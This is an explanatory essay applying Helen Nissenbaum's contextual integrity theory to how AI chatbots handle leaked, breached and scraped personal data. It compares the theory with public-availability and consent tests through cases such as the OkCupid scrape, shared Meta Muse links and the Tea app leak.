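# Contextual integrity as a standard for how AI models should treat leaked personal data

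## Leaked personal data and the theory of contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has developed since the late 1990s. Under this theory, people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the relevant social setting. For example, a patient may share medical details with a doctor, but the doctor may not pass them to an advertiser. Developers of AI models can use the theory as a standard for handling leaked personal data, which are records about identifiable people that have left their original setting through a breach, an accidental exposure or scraping (the bulk copying of web pages by software).

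A user might upload a customer file stolen from an online shop and ask a chatbot what it contains about a named neighbour. The file lists her address, her phone number and two years of orders. The chatbot had no part in the theft, the user already has the file, and other people may be able to download it too. But the neighbour gave the shop her address to receive parcels, and she doesn't know that someone on her street can look up what she buys. A developer could decide how the chatbot should respond by asking whether the information is already public, or whether the neighbour agreed to this use. Under contextual integrity, the developer would instead ask who is sharing what information, about whom, with whom, and on what terms.

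### How personal data gets out

The shop's file is breached data, meaning that someone took or exposed it without the holder's permission. AI companies now hold a good deal of material that can also be breached. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that Fireworks AI had disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some users' chats with Notion's AI assistant.

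In an accidental exposure, the holder leaves the data unprotected, so nobody has to break in. In October 2026, researchers at the security site Cybernews described a case at 302.ai, a service that gives its customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. They had found 17.6 million of the company's files in a cloud storage folder that anyone could open (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts, the models' replies and timestamps. Some logs contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Others came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The data went offline after the researchers contacted the company. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental, and they found no evidence that malicious actors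 had accessed or downloaded the files.

In November 2026, by contrast, unidentified parties accessed confidential user data that the Chinese AI company MiniMax had left exposed, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). The data included material from users who had opted out of having it stored. Well-meaning people who find exposed data also copy it. The researcher in 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* could access 300 million messages through a misconfigured database and extracted a million of them to analyze. For a model, the difference between a breach and an accidental exposure is therefore smaller than it looks, because someone has already copied any file that a user uploads from an open storage folder.

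Scraped data comes from pages that anyone, or any logged-in user, could view. But scraping gathers those pages into one searchable file, which survives even if the people in it delete their accounts.

Users often combine leaked records with public records and data-broker files, which are not leaked. Public records, such as court files and property registers, are open by law. Data-broker files are profiles that companies assemble and sell. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) discusses an early example. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with actual and inferred details of about 120 million people in the United States, including their age, marital status, household income and "purchasing propensity". The companies dropped the product in January 1991 after receiving an estimated 30,000 letters of protest, but their executives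 continued to insist that it would not have violated anyone's privacy.

Files of leaked personal data are rarely labeled by source, and stolen, brokered and scraped data get mixed because thieves steal from brokers and sellers pad stolen data with scraped profiles. Knowing how a record got out is useful, but it does not determine what a model may do with it.

### Compiling, summarizing and acting

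Compiling means assembling a dossier on one person from several sources. This can be harmful even when each piece of information is harmless on its own. Nissenbaum's 1998 paper describes a man going about his business on a day in April 1997. One person notices his chinos and blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him talking to his son's teacher, and a fourth spots him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each observer knows almost nothing about him, but anyone who could combine the four observations would know a good deal that he never chose to tell anybody.

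Summarizing reworks material that the user already has, for example by pulling out a neighbour's row or turning a folder of chat logs into a paragraph on each person who wrote them. Even though the user already has the data, a three-line answer exposes the people in it more than an unread file with a million rows does. Nissenbaum made a similar point about paper court records. Anyone could see them, but having to travel to the courthouse and copy them gave people what she called "de facto protection", and computerization took most of it away.

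A model acts on leaked records when it uses them to do something in the world, such as writing to the neighbour at her leaked email address, trying her leaked password on another site, or sending her order history to her employer. This has become a practical matter with AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as search, files or email to carry out a task in several steps. An agent may also perform all the operations in a single job, searching for a person, condensing what it finds and then contacting them, without the user having asked for each step.

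### Where the theory came from

Nissenbaum arrived at contextual integrity by thinking about facts that nobody had kept secret. Philosophers and lawyers had mostly defended privacy in intimate life or privacy against the government. Some defined the right to privacy very narrowly. William Parent, whom the 1998 paper argues against, limited it to personal information that does not appear in any public source. On his view, a fact printed in a newspaper permanently loses protection, and the people who wrote to Lotus were confused.

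Nissenbaum thought a theory that strays so far from what people mean by privacy is of little help. She granted, though, that indignation alone proves nothing, and looked for its source. She traced it to the practices of moving information out of the context in which someone collected it and combining records from different places. People tell their doctor about their bodies and a loan officer about their money without complaint. Explicit and tacit norms govern how much and what kind of information fits each relationship. She wrote that contextual integrity is maintained where people respect these norms. She admitted that she did not yet have a theory of contexts.

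Nissenbaum (2004), in the law review article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that different areas of social life distribute goods by different rules. The article distinguished norms of appropriateness, about which information belongs in a setting, from norms of distribution, about where it may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrated norms of appropriateness with a medical visit, where the patient's physical condition is a proper topic and the patient's salary is not. Nissenbaum (2007), in the short essay *Privacy in Context*, dropped the distinction, explaining that attempts to state the theory formally had shown appropriateness and distribution to be parts of a single kind of norm.

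*Privacy in Context* (2010) gave the full statement of the theory. It defines a context as a structured social setting, such as health care, education or commerce, with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. An informational norm is a shared expectation in such a setting about which flows of information are appropriate. The theory has since become close to orthodoxy. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, cites a review of scientists who discuss the theory, which found varying degrees of comprehension "but no dissenters". This is better evidence that the theory is influential than that it is true, since people who reject a theory often don't write about it.

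### The five parameters

An information flow is any passage of information from one party to another. Nissenbaum describes it by five parameters:

- **Subject:** the person the information is about.
- **Sender:** the party who passes it on.
- **Recipient:** the party who gets it.
- **Information type:** what sort of information it is, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a home address.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence, by consent, by sale or by legal order.

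The theory classifies the subject, sender and recipient by role. It matters whether someone receives a diagnosis as a physician, an employer or a friend, and the same person can hold all of these roles at different times.

The transmission principle, the condition under which information moves, is the least familiar item. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, compares it to a sluicegate and gives the example of a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the information type is the contents of a credit report. The transmission principle is "with the information subject's signed waiver". Consent is one principle among many, which is why Nissenbaum thinks that theories of privacy as personal control mistake one part of privacy for all of it. Lecture slides by Nissenbaum (2013) list "steal" and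 "coerce" alongside "buy" and "sell". An analyst can therefore record theft as a transmission principle like any other, and judge separately whether the norms of the setting allow it.

A description that leaves out a parameter is ambiguous. "The clinic shared patient data" could describe a routine referral or a serious privacy violation. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points to two large surveys in which people judged short scenarios. Their judgments were sensitive to all five parameters, and different people could interpret an incomplete description differently. Nissenbaum co-wrote both studies, so they aren't independent evidence for the theory, but they did test it empirically.

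The theory's five parameters may not be enough. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth, for how the recipient uses the information, because American privacy rules for health and finance often depend on use. Nissenbaum writes in the same article that she is "increasingly persuaded". The gap is clearest when a model acts on leaked records. A user who has the neighbour's address can turn up at her door without passing the address to anyone.

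### An ordinary flow: patient to doctor

A patient tells a doctor about a rash and a recent sexual encounter. The patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, and the information type is symptoms and sexual history. The transmission principle is confidentiality, under which the doctor may not pass the information on. Reciprocity, a normal principle between friends, does not apply, so the doctor is not expected to share similar information in return.

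The theory relies heavily on the purpose of the confidentiality norm. In her 2007 essay, Nissenbaum argues that people with a stigmatized condition might not seek care if they could not count on confidentiality. This would harm them and, if the disease is sexually transmitted, others too. Confidentiality therefore serves health care as a whole as well as the patient's feelings. The same reasoning supports an exception for physicians, who must report certain diseases to public health officials. *Privacy in Context* accepts this reporting because it serves the values of health care itself, rather than on the basis of a general trade-off between patients' interests and everyone else's.

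Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow offensive. *Bit by Bit* notes in section 6.6.3 that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their medical records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The records are equally sensitive in both cases, but the recipient is different, and the transmission principle has changed from professional care to sale.

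### Sharing does not end the norms

The theory's central claim is therefore that people share information under norms, which still apply after the information has left their hands. *Privacy in Context* argues against the view that information shared with anyone is "up for grabs", which Nissenbaum says ignores who the recipients are. In the 1998 paper, she borrows an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, in which a woman active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco may keep her sexuality from her family and coworkers in Sacramento. Her public activism does not entitle a stranger to confront her about her sexuality at work.

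Applied to the neighbour, the comparison looks like this:

| Parameter | The neighbour orders from the shop | The chatbot answers the user |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The neighbour | The neighbour |
| Sender | The neighbour, as customer | The chatbot, working from a stolen copy |
| Recipient | The shop, as merchant | The user, who has no part in the sale |
| Information type | Address, phone number, orders | The same |
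| Transmission principle | For completing a purchase | By theft, then on request |

The upload is a flow too, from the user to the company that runs the chatbot.

One objection is that norms lapse once people expect them to be broken. The 1998 paper draws this objection from a US Supreme Court case on aerial police surveillance, in which Justice O'Connor reasoned that people cannot expect to be free of observation from heights where the public regularly flies. By the same logic, if customer databases leak every week, people will come to expect leaks and the norm against them will lapse. Nissenbaum replied that at least some norms must protect something of value beyond the convention itself. This reply is strong for medicine, where patients who expect exposure avoid seeking care. It is weaker for a shop, whose customers may merely give a false phone number. The case for the shop's norm rests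 more on the harm a leak could do to an individual customer, who may have moved house to get away from someone.

Some uses of a leaked file can still be appropriate. Nissenbaum expressly declines to treat data leakage as a privacy harm in itself, because the test in her theory is whether a flow is appropriate, not whether it is stopped. If the shop's own staff gave a model the same stolen file to work out which customers to warn, the subject and the information type would be unchanged, but the recipient would be the merchant the neighbour originally gave her address to, and she would receive the warning.

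## Three tests for using leaked data: public availability, consent and contextual integrity

The shop's staff and the curious user want rows from the same stolen file, and under contextual integrity only the staff should get them. A developer might prefer a rule that does not depend on who is asking. Two simpler rules are widely used. The public-availability test allows people to freely use information that anyone can already obtain. The consent test allows them to use personal information only as its subject has agreed.

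### The case for public availability

Suppose the thief has posted the shop's file on an open forum. A defender of the public-availability test would say that the harm is done. If a chatbot refuses to read the file, the file stays on the forum, and the user can still open it in a spreadsheet and search for the neighbour's name. The refusal delays the user by a minute and does not protect the neighbour. It also stops the chatbot from helping people with good reasons to ask, such as customers who want to know whether they are in the file.

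Fairness is another argument for the test. Banks, insurers and police forces can buy large files on ordinary people from data brokers. A tenant who wants to check a landlord usually can't, and a cautious chatbot doesn't help. The test is also easy to apply. A model can't verify who a user is or what they plan to do, but with web search it can often find out whether information is online.

These arguments are enough for some requests. Nobody benefits when a model declines to repeat what a senator said in a televised speech. With leaked data, though, it is often wrong to say that the harm is already done. Anyone can read a posted file, but most people never will. The neighbour may care much less about the strangers who have downloaded her address than about one former partner who has not found it yet, in which case most of the harm to her is still to come.

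### Practical obscurity

The US Supreme Court dealt with a version of this argument in *Justice Department v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (March 1989). The Reporters Committee, the press-freedom group that brought the case, described its origins in *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009). In 1978 the committee and a CBS reporter, Robert Schakne, asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers named Medico. Investigators in Pennsylvania suspected the brothers' company of ties to organized crime and of winning defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three brothers after they died, but refused to release the record of Charles, who was still alive.

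The records were rap sheets, which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. The individual entries were public, typically at a county courthouse or sheriff's office, and a federal appeals court had rejected the FBI's privacy claim partly for that reason. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, although two justices did not join Justice Stevens's opinion. Stevens reasoned that the scattered entries were practically obscure because few people would make the effort to find them, and that Medico had a privacy interest in keeping them that way. He reasoned that a computerized compilation would remove this protection. The U.S. Department of Justice's guidance for federal agencies, *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), also quotes his point that if the information had really been freely available, there would have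 been no reason to use the Freedom of Information Act to get it.

Someone who asks a chatbot to find or assemble a person's records does not yet have them in a usable form, so a refusal may protect the person the records describe. But people also ask chatbots for things they could easily find themselves, so the request alone doesn't show how much effort the model would save them.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press lost the case and has an interest in criticizing it, but its complaints are serious. To get records that name another living person, a requester now has to show that the records would reveal something about the government's conduct, which is hard to do without having them. The committee describes a man who asked for documents he had obtained under the Act several years earlier. A federal appeals court turned him down because he could not show that they were still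 freely available. Practical obscurity also protects powerful people. The Supreme Court accepted that the public had some reason to want to know about a defense contractor's criminal record, but held that the Act was not meant to serve that kind of public interest.

Obscurity depends on the effort needed to find things, and that effort shrinks every year. In 2004 Utah's Judicial Council called practical obscurity a useful protection that might turn out to be "a quaint, Luddite notion", and it recommended putting court records online anyway. If privacy were only the difficulty of finding things, any tool that removed the difficulty would also remove the objection to using it. The Supreme Court avoided this problem by treating obscurity as worth protecting, but it did not fully explain why. Contextual integrity supplies a reason, since a faster search tool doesn't change the norms under which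 people gave their information.

### The "already public" defense

Academic researchers have also defended their work by pointing to public availability. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, examined the "Tastes, Ties, and Time" project. Sociologists at Harvard and UCLA downloaded the Facebook profiles of an entire class of first-year students, repeated this each year, and added the university's housing records. They had permission from Facebook and the university but did not ask the students. In September 2008 they released the first year's data without names and described the source only as a college in the northeastern United States.

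Within days, Zimmer had identified the school as Harvard College without opening the dataset. He used the researchers' public remarks and the freely available codebook, which listed majors that only Harvard offered. The codebook also showed that the data included just one student from Delaware, one from Montana and one who identified as Albanian. Anyone who could identify one of these students might also learn the student's political views or sexual preference.

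Jason Kaufman, who led the project, replied that the dataset contained almost nothing that wasn't on Facebook. He compared the work to sitting in a public square and taking notes on the people there, which nobody needs permission to do. Zimmer thought the comparison was false. An observer in a square sees whoever happens to be there, cannot watch everyone at once, and learns only what is visible. The sociologists had a list of names and email addresses from the university, and they collected the politics, friendships and sexual interests of a whole class.

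The profiles weren't clearly public either. Facebook let students restrict a profile to other members of their university's network, and the researchers had hired assistants from inside that network, who could see profiles that outsiders couldn't. The researchers acknowledged in their codebook that a profile was public or private only from the perspective of the assistant who had downloaded it. Assistants could view 1,446 of the 1,640 students' profiles, but that figure does not separate the profiles open to everyone from the ones open only to the Harvard network. The public-availability test can't give a single yes or no answer for many of these profiles, because access depended on the viewer.

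The researchers had a reasonable reply, which was that no student seemed to have suffered any harm (Parry, 2011). Zimmer answers that harm is the wrong measure, because taking people's information out of its intended setting and putting it in a database offends their dignity even if nobody uses it against them. A less abstract objection is that nobody could have known in 2008 that the students would escape harm. The dataset is now offline and other researchers can no longer use it, according to *Tastes, Ties, and Time* in Bit by Bit.

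In May 2016 two Danish researchers, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær, scraped the profiles of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid and published them with usernames attached. The data included political leanings, drug use and intimate sexual details, as Hackett reported in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (2016). When someone asked Kirkegaard whether the team had tried to anonymize the data, he replied, "No. Data is already public." In their draft paper, the researchers argued that releasing the data "merely presents it in a more useful form" (quoted in Zimmer, *OkCupid Study Reveals the Perils of Big-Data Science*, 2016).

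The word "merely" understates what the release changed. OkCupid's users filled in their profiles for possible partners to read one at a time. With the file, a stranger could sort 70,000 people by drug use. Some of the data also hadn't been open to everyone. According to Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published*, a Google search for a username would turn up parts of some profiles, but people had to log in to see the rest.

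The site hosting the OkCupid dataset removed it a day after the news outlet Vox reported on it. By then people had downloaded it more than 500 times, according to Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*. Removing the file made new copies harder to get but did not erase the existing ones.

### Reachable by anyone, published by no one

OkCupid's users had posted their profiles for strangers to find. People who shared a conversation from Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, had only created a link to it, though anyone with the link could open the page. In October the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links without being given them, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026).

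*Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how outsiders could find shared Muse conversations. Each shared page had its own hostname, the part of a web address that identifies a site, which Muse built from the conversation's title and a random code. When a recipient opened the link, their browser looked up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), which works like a phone book for the internet. Commercial archives record such lookups to help security analysts trace attacks, and their customers can search the records. One search for Muse's domain produced a list of shared pages, including their titles, so people could find the pages even if the random codes were too long to guess.

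Claroc's researchers opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were mundane, such as small firms' price quotes and event calendars. Others held a business owner's loan application, a company's internal revenue review, a job candidate's notes for a confidential call with a recruiter, and a vacation calendar for a whole workforce. Claroc found no evidence that anyone had misused the pages. Meta suspended the feature on October 20, two days after Claroc published its findings. That day, 40 pages that had been open no longer loaded, but the titles are still in the archives.

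Read literally, the public-availability test would have allowed anyone to use all of this material while the pages were open, even though nobody had published it. Publishing something means addressing it to the public, and the loan applicant had only made a link to share. Meta's help page warned that anyone with a link could see the chat, so users accepted some risk that a recipient would forward it, but they had no reason to expect a searchable list. A model with web search can tell that a page loads, which is weak evidence that anyone intended the public to read it.

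A defender of the public availability test could count information as public only if someone entitled to publish it has done so. This rule is better, and it is close to the one in some privacy laws, but it is no longer easy to apply. The model has to consider who released the information, to whom and with what right, and these are most of the questions it would have to answer under contextual integrity.

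### The case for consent

The classic foundation of the consent test is *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) by the legal scholar Alan Westin, who defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to determine for themselves "when, how, and to what extent information about them is communicated to others". On this view, privacy is a kind of control that people exercise by giving or refusing consent.

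A good reason to let people decide is that they know their own circumstances. The neighbour knows whether a former partner is looking for her, while the shop, the chatbot and the user do not. She also shouldn't have to explain her history to a stranger to keep her address private, and under the consent test she doesn't. Her agreement was only with the shop, so the test gives a clear answer on breached data without estimating harm. It also rules out the Harvard and OkCupid datasets, since neither team asked the people in them for consent.

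But the consent test gives a veto to some people who should not have one. In 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners published the Panama Papers, an investigation based on 11.5 million leaked documents from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. The journalists reported on politicians' links to offshore companies, and Iceland's prime minister stepped aside within days. Few of those politicians would have consented, so a model that followed the consent test would have refused to help the journalists read the files.

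Court records are a more ordinary example of the same problem. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* points out that people usually have no choice about giving personal information to courts and government agencies. The records are public whether or not those people consent, so a strict consent test would close most of them.

The consent test is also little help with people who appear in someone else's records. One Muse user shared the vacation calendar, but it named dozens of employees. The candidate's notes for the recruiter's call identified a contact inside an AI company. A user who tells a chatbot about her sister's illness can consent to the use of her own words, but her sister may not know about the conversation. Requiring consent from everyone named in a document would prevent a model from helping a user answer an email that mentions a colleague, while accepting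 the uploader's consent alone would leave everyone else in the document without protection.

Consent can also be too easy to obtain. Zimmer notes that people often click through online agreements without reading them. If Meta's help page counts as notice and pressing the share button counts as agreement, then Muse's users consented to let anyone who found a link read their loan applications, which few of them would accept.

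Sometimes it is also impossible to ask for consent in time. Someone who finds an exposed file and wants to warn the people in it has to read some of it to learn who they are. Under a strict consent test, the finder may not read the file until those people agree, so the finder cannot identify them to ask.

### Consent as one transmission principle

Defenders of consent usually respond by adding exceptions for journalism, public records and emergencies. The exceptions are sensible, but the idea of consent doesn't explain them or show which ones to allow. Contextual integrity treats consent as only one possible transmission principle, so which exceptions to allow depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a witness under subpoena has to testify even if she doesn't want to, and a friend who hears about a divorce is expected to keep it private even without a formal agreement.

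In some settings consent isn't enough. A secret ballot protects voters from bribery and threats only if they can't prove how they voted, so even a voter who wants to show a marked ballot to a buyer should not be allowed to. The same reasoning applies when an employer asks job applicants to approve a search of leaked medical records. Applicants who need the job will agree, and the employer shouldn't read the records even if they do.

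The main advantage of contextual integrity is that it can allow the journalist's request and refuse the stranger's without a list of special exceptions. Its main drawback is that it requires judgment, so two careful people may disagree about whether a landlord should see a tenant's old court case. A developer who mostly wants consistent answers would do better with one of the simpler tests.

Contextual integrity also depends on facts about the user that a model usually can't check. In the 1989 case, the Supreme Court told agencies to ignore who was requesting a record and why, except when people requested their own information. The U.S. Department of Justice summarized the rule as "disclosure to one is disclosure to all". Chatbots face a similar problem, because if a model opens stolen files for users who say they are reporters, anyone can get access by making that claim. A workable version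 of contextual integrity therefore can't rely on the job a user claims to have. The model has to give more weight to the request itself, including which details the user wants, about whom, and what the answer would let them do.

### The three tests in law

Neither European Union nor California privacy law treats everything reachable online as free to use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public information. A company that copies a name and address from a web page is processing personal data, just as if it had copied them from a stolen file. It needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. If the company didn't get the data directly from the person, it usually has to tell that person it has the data and say whether the source was public.

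For sensitive data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sex life, the GDPR contains something closer to a public-availability test. Companies may not process such data without a specific exception, and one exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Data posted by a thief doesn't qualify, because the person it concerns didn't make it public. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In 2024, in a case he had brought against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that this did not entitle the company to target advertising at him by processing other data about his sexual orientation, collected from outside apps and websites.

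The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so a user who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity may fall outside it. The exemption does not extend to the company that provides the chatbot.

California's Consumer Privacy Act, which voters amended in 2020, goes further toward public availability. It excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers only lawfully available government records, information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public, and information passed on by someone the consumer told, unless the consumer had restricted it to a specific audience.

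A stolen customer file does not count as publicly available, however many people have downloaded it, because the act requires that information be made available "lawfully". The case is more arguable once newspapers have reported the file's contents, and the act separately excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public concern. Scraped data has to be judged page by page. A profile that its owner left open to everyone probably counts as publicly available, while one that only Harvard students could see probably does not.

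Californians mostly have a right to opt out of the sale of their data, which is weaker than a right to be asked first. Illinois comes closer to a consent test, because its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a person's written release before it collects a scan of their face. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from billions of photos scraped from the web, argued that it was using public images. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under the act by agreeing to stop offering the database to most private companies in the United States.

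Lawmakers and judges have also protected journalism that a strict consent test would block. The GDPR requires EU countries to provide exemptions for journalism. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call, because the call concerned a public matter and the host had played no part in the interception. The ruling is narrow and would not protect someone who wants to look through a neighbour's leaked purchase records.

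The closest legal counterparts to contextual integrity are rules that depend on roles and purposes. Under US health privacy rules, a hospital may send a patient's records to another doctor for treatment without the patient's authorization, but it needs written authorization to use them for most marketing. The GDPR lists the context in which a company collected data among the things to consider before using it for a new purpose. The US health rules bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but they don't apply to whoever downloads a stolen record. The norms in Nissenbaum's theory still apply to that person, which is a reason for a developer to look beyond legal compliance when writing a model's rules.

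### Five requests about one file

To compare the tests, suppose the shop's stolen file is on an open forum and five people each give it to a chatbot. The neighbour wants to see her own record. A journalist is checking whether the mayor bought furniture for his house with city money. An employer wants to know what a job applicant buys, and a stranger wants the neighbour's address. A breach responder on the shop's staff needs a list of customers to warn.

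The verdicts below assume that all five are telling the truth and that the consent test has none of the exceptions its defenders would add.

| Request | Public availability | Consent | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record | Allow | Allow, for her record only | Allow, for her record only |
| Journalist | Allow | Refuse, since the mayor has not agreed | Allow for purchases that bear on city money, leaving out other customers |
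| Employer | Allow | Refuse, unless the applicant agrees | Refuse, even with a signed waiver, because private purchases have no place in hiring |
| Stranger | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Breach responder | Allow | Refuse, unless customers agreed to this use in advance | Allow, for the details needed to warn them |

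## How to judge one request by contextual integrity, step by step

Two reviewers who both accept contextual integrity can still disagree about the shop's stolen file if each relies on instinct. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum set out a nine-step procedure for working through a case. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, list guiding questions for each step. Adapted to a request that someone makes to a chatbot, the steps are:

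1. Describe the request as an information flow.
2. Identify the social setting, including the activities and purposes that the information belongs to.
3. Identify the subject, sender and recipient.
4. Identify the transmission principle.
5. Find the established norms of the setting, and note where the flow departs from them.
6. Reach a provisional verdict.
7. Consider moral and political factors, such as harm, freedom, fairness and power.
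8. Ask what those factors mean for the purposes of the setting.
9. Decide for or against the flow.

An evaluator can stop at step 6 if the flow conforms to the norms, because Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider explain in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* that such a flow needs no further analysis. If the flow breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it, the evaluator must complete the remaining steps.

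### Why a departure is not a final verdict

Nissenbaum calls a departure from the norms a prima facie violation, meaning that it looks wrong until someone shows otherwise. In her article on the "data food chain", she gives two reasons not to end the evaluation there. First, new flows can be very useful, and a theory that rejected all of them would be extremely conservative. For example, the first hospitals to put test results online departed from the norm that a doctor delivers them in person. Second, the established norms may be bad. If everyone at a company keeps pay secret, an employee who publishes a salary list breaches a norm, but the list may show that the company underpays women. An evaluator who could only compare flows with norms could not criticize the secrecy.

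Nissenbaum still gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, because she presumes they reflect a compromise among people with different interests. She expects critics to call this naive and say that many norms survive because they suit the powerful. She replies with the hope that a careful evaluation is as likely as any method to expose such norms.

The evaluation covers the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In many privacy debates, people weigh only interests, such as those of patients against those of employers who want healthy recruits. In arguing for medical confidentiality, Nissenbaum also considers what exposure would do to health care itself.

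Zimmer (2018) applied the whole procedure to the OkCupid release. The researchers had left usernames in the data so that others could later add photos and profile text, which might have helped research. Zimmer found that the release did not benefit the site's users and damaged the community they had joined, so he upheld the provisional verdict against it.

### The Tea leak

Tea is an app on which women anonymously share notes about men they might date. According to PetaPixel's *Hackers Leak 72,000 Photos From Controversial Women-Only App 'Tea'* (2025), users can browse a feed of photos of men posted by other women, label a man a "red flag" or a "green flag", and search for his criminal history. To join, a woman had to upload a photo of herself, and thousands sent a picture of their driver's license, according to The Record's *Tea app data theft scandal worsens as stolen IDs leaked*. LatestLY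 reported that the app claimed to delete the images after verification.

Tea reached the top of Apple's US App Store in July 2025, and on Friday of that week, July 25, the company confirmed a leak (Fortune, 2025). According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison's *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, the leak included about 72,000 images: about 13,000 selfies and photo IDs from account verification, and 59,000 images from posts, comments and direct messages. The company said all of them dated from before February 2024. It described the 59,000 images as "publicly viewable in the app", which is an odd description of images from direct messages.

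Tea blamed unauthorized access to an old storage system. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tea app fallout worsens as leaked selfies used in rating site* says some reports disputed that it was a hack, because users of the anonymous message board 4chan had found the files at a web address that anyone could open. The dispute makes little difference to the women. 404 Media's *Women Dating Safety App 'Tea' Breached, Users' IDs Posted to 4chan* quotes someone in a thread urging others to grab the licenses and face pictures before the database was shut down.

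FOX 13 Seattle reported that someone then made a now-offline website for rating the women's selfies, and that a map still in circulation allegedly plotted locations tied to the photos. The outlet did not confirm that the map was accurate, but it is plausible because many of the photos contained location data, according to Willison. Phones often save this data inside the image file.

### From sign-up to request

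Suppose a stranger uploads the leaked folder to a chatbot, picks out one woman's selfie and asks where she lives. Three flows are involved, which an evaluator can write in the order subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle:

- Sign-up: (the woman; the woman, as applicant; Tea, as verifier; selfie or license; to check who she is, then delete)
- Leak: (the woman; 4chan users; anyone online; the same images, with any location data inside them; taken without permission and passed on without conditions)
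- Request: (the woman; the chatbot; a stranger; where she lives; on request, from a leaked copy)

The evaluator next identifies the setting. "Context" can mean a platform, an industry, a business model or a social domain, and Kumar and colleagues recommend using the social domain. The setting here is therefore dating, specifically women's efforts to date safely, rather than the Tea app. An identity check is a smaller setting within it, with norms that people know from bars and banks. Whoever checks a license uses it to confirm something and does not pass it around.

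Transmission principles are harder to spot, because people rarely state them. Kumar and colleagues searched interviews about fitness trackers for remarks that amounted to "this information flow is fine if...", and found eleven different conditions, including familiar ones such as consent and secrecy. One interviewee was happy for a doctor to know about their exercise, but less happy for the information to be in a file. Similarly, the women who joined Tea could have said that the app may look at a license if it then deletes the picture.

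Tea had broken that condition before anyone copied the files. The company said it had stored the data to meet law enforcement requirements on preventing cyberbullying, according to Engadget's *Tea app suffers breach, exposing thousands of user images*. A legal duty to keep records for investigators doesn't justify leaving them where anyone can open them.

The subject is the same in the stranger's request as in the sign-up, but the sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle have all changed. None of these changes fits the norms of an identity check or of dating, so the provisional verdict is that answering would violate the woman's privacy.

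The next step is to weigh moral and political factors. The woman could be stalked, while the stranger loses very little if the chatbot refuses. Fairness to the men whose photos Tea's users posted without asking is a poor reason to grant the request. Those men have a reasonable complaint about the app, but a verification selfie doesn't show that the woman ever posted about anyone, and her address wouldn't help a man answer an accusation.

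The purposes of the setting also count against the request. Women can warn each other about a violent man only if he can't easily find out who they are. If identity checks lead to exposure, some women will stay away, and others will refuse to prove who they are, which makes it easier for men to join under false names. Every part of the evaluation supports refusal, so how an evaluator weighs the parts doesn't matter here.

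### Changing who asks

Now suppose the woman herself uploads the folder and asks what it reveals about her. She is both the recipient and the subject, and no norm of dating or identity checks prevents her from learning what strangers can see. The chatbot can tell her that her license is in the folder, that it shows her address, and that her selfie contains coordinates, but it should leave out everyone else's data.

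A security analyst is a less obvious case. Tea said it had engaged outside cybersecurity experts, who would need to know how many licenses had leaked, which photos held location data and which users to warn. No woman who signed up had agreed to let another company look at her license, so this flow departs from the norms and the provisional verdict is against it. The evaluation reverses that verdict because the analyst's work protects the women and helps make the app safe to use again, provided the analyst keeps the files confidential and looks at no more than the job requires.

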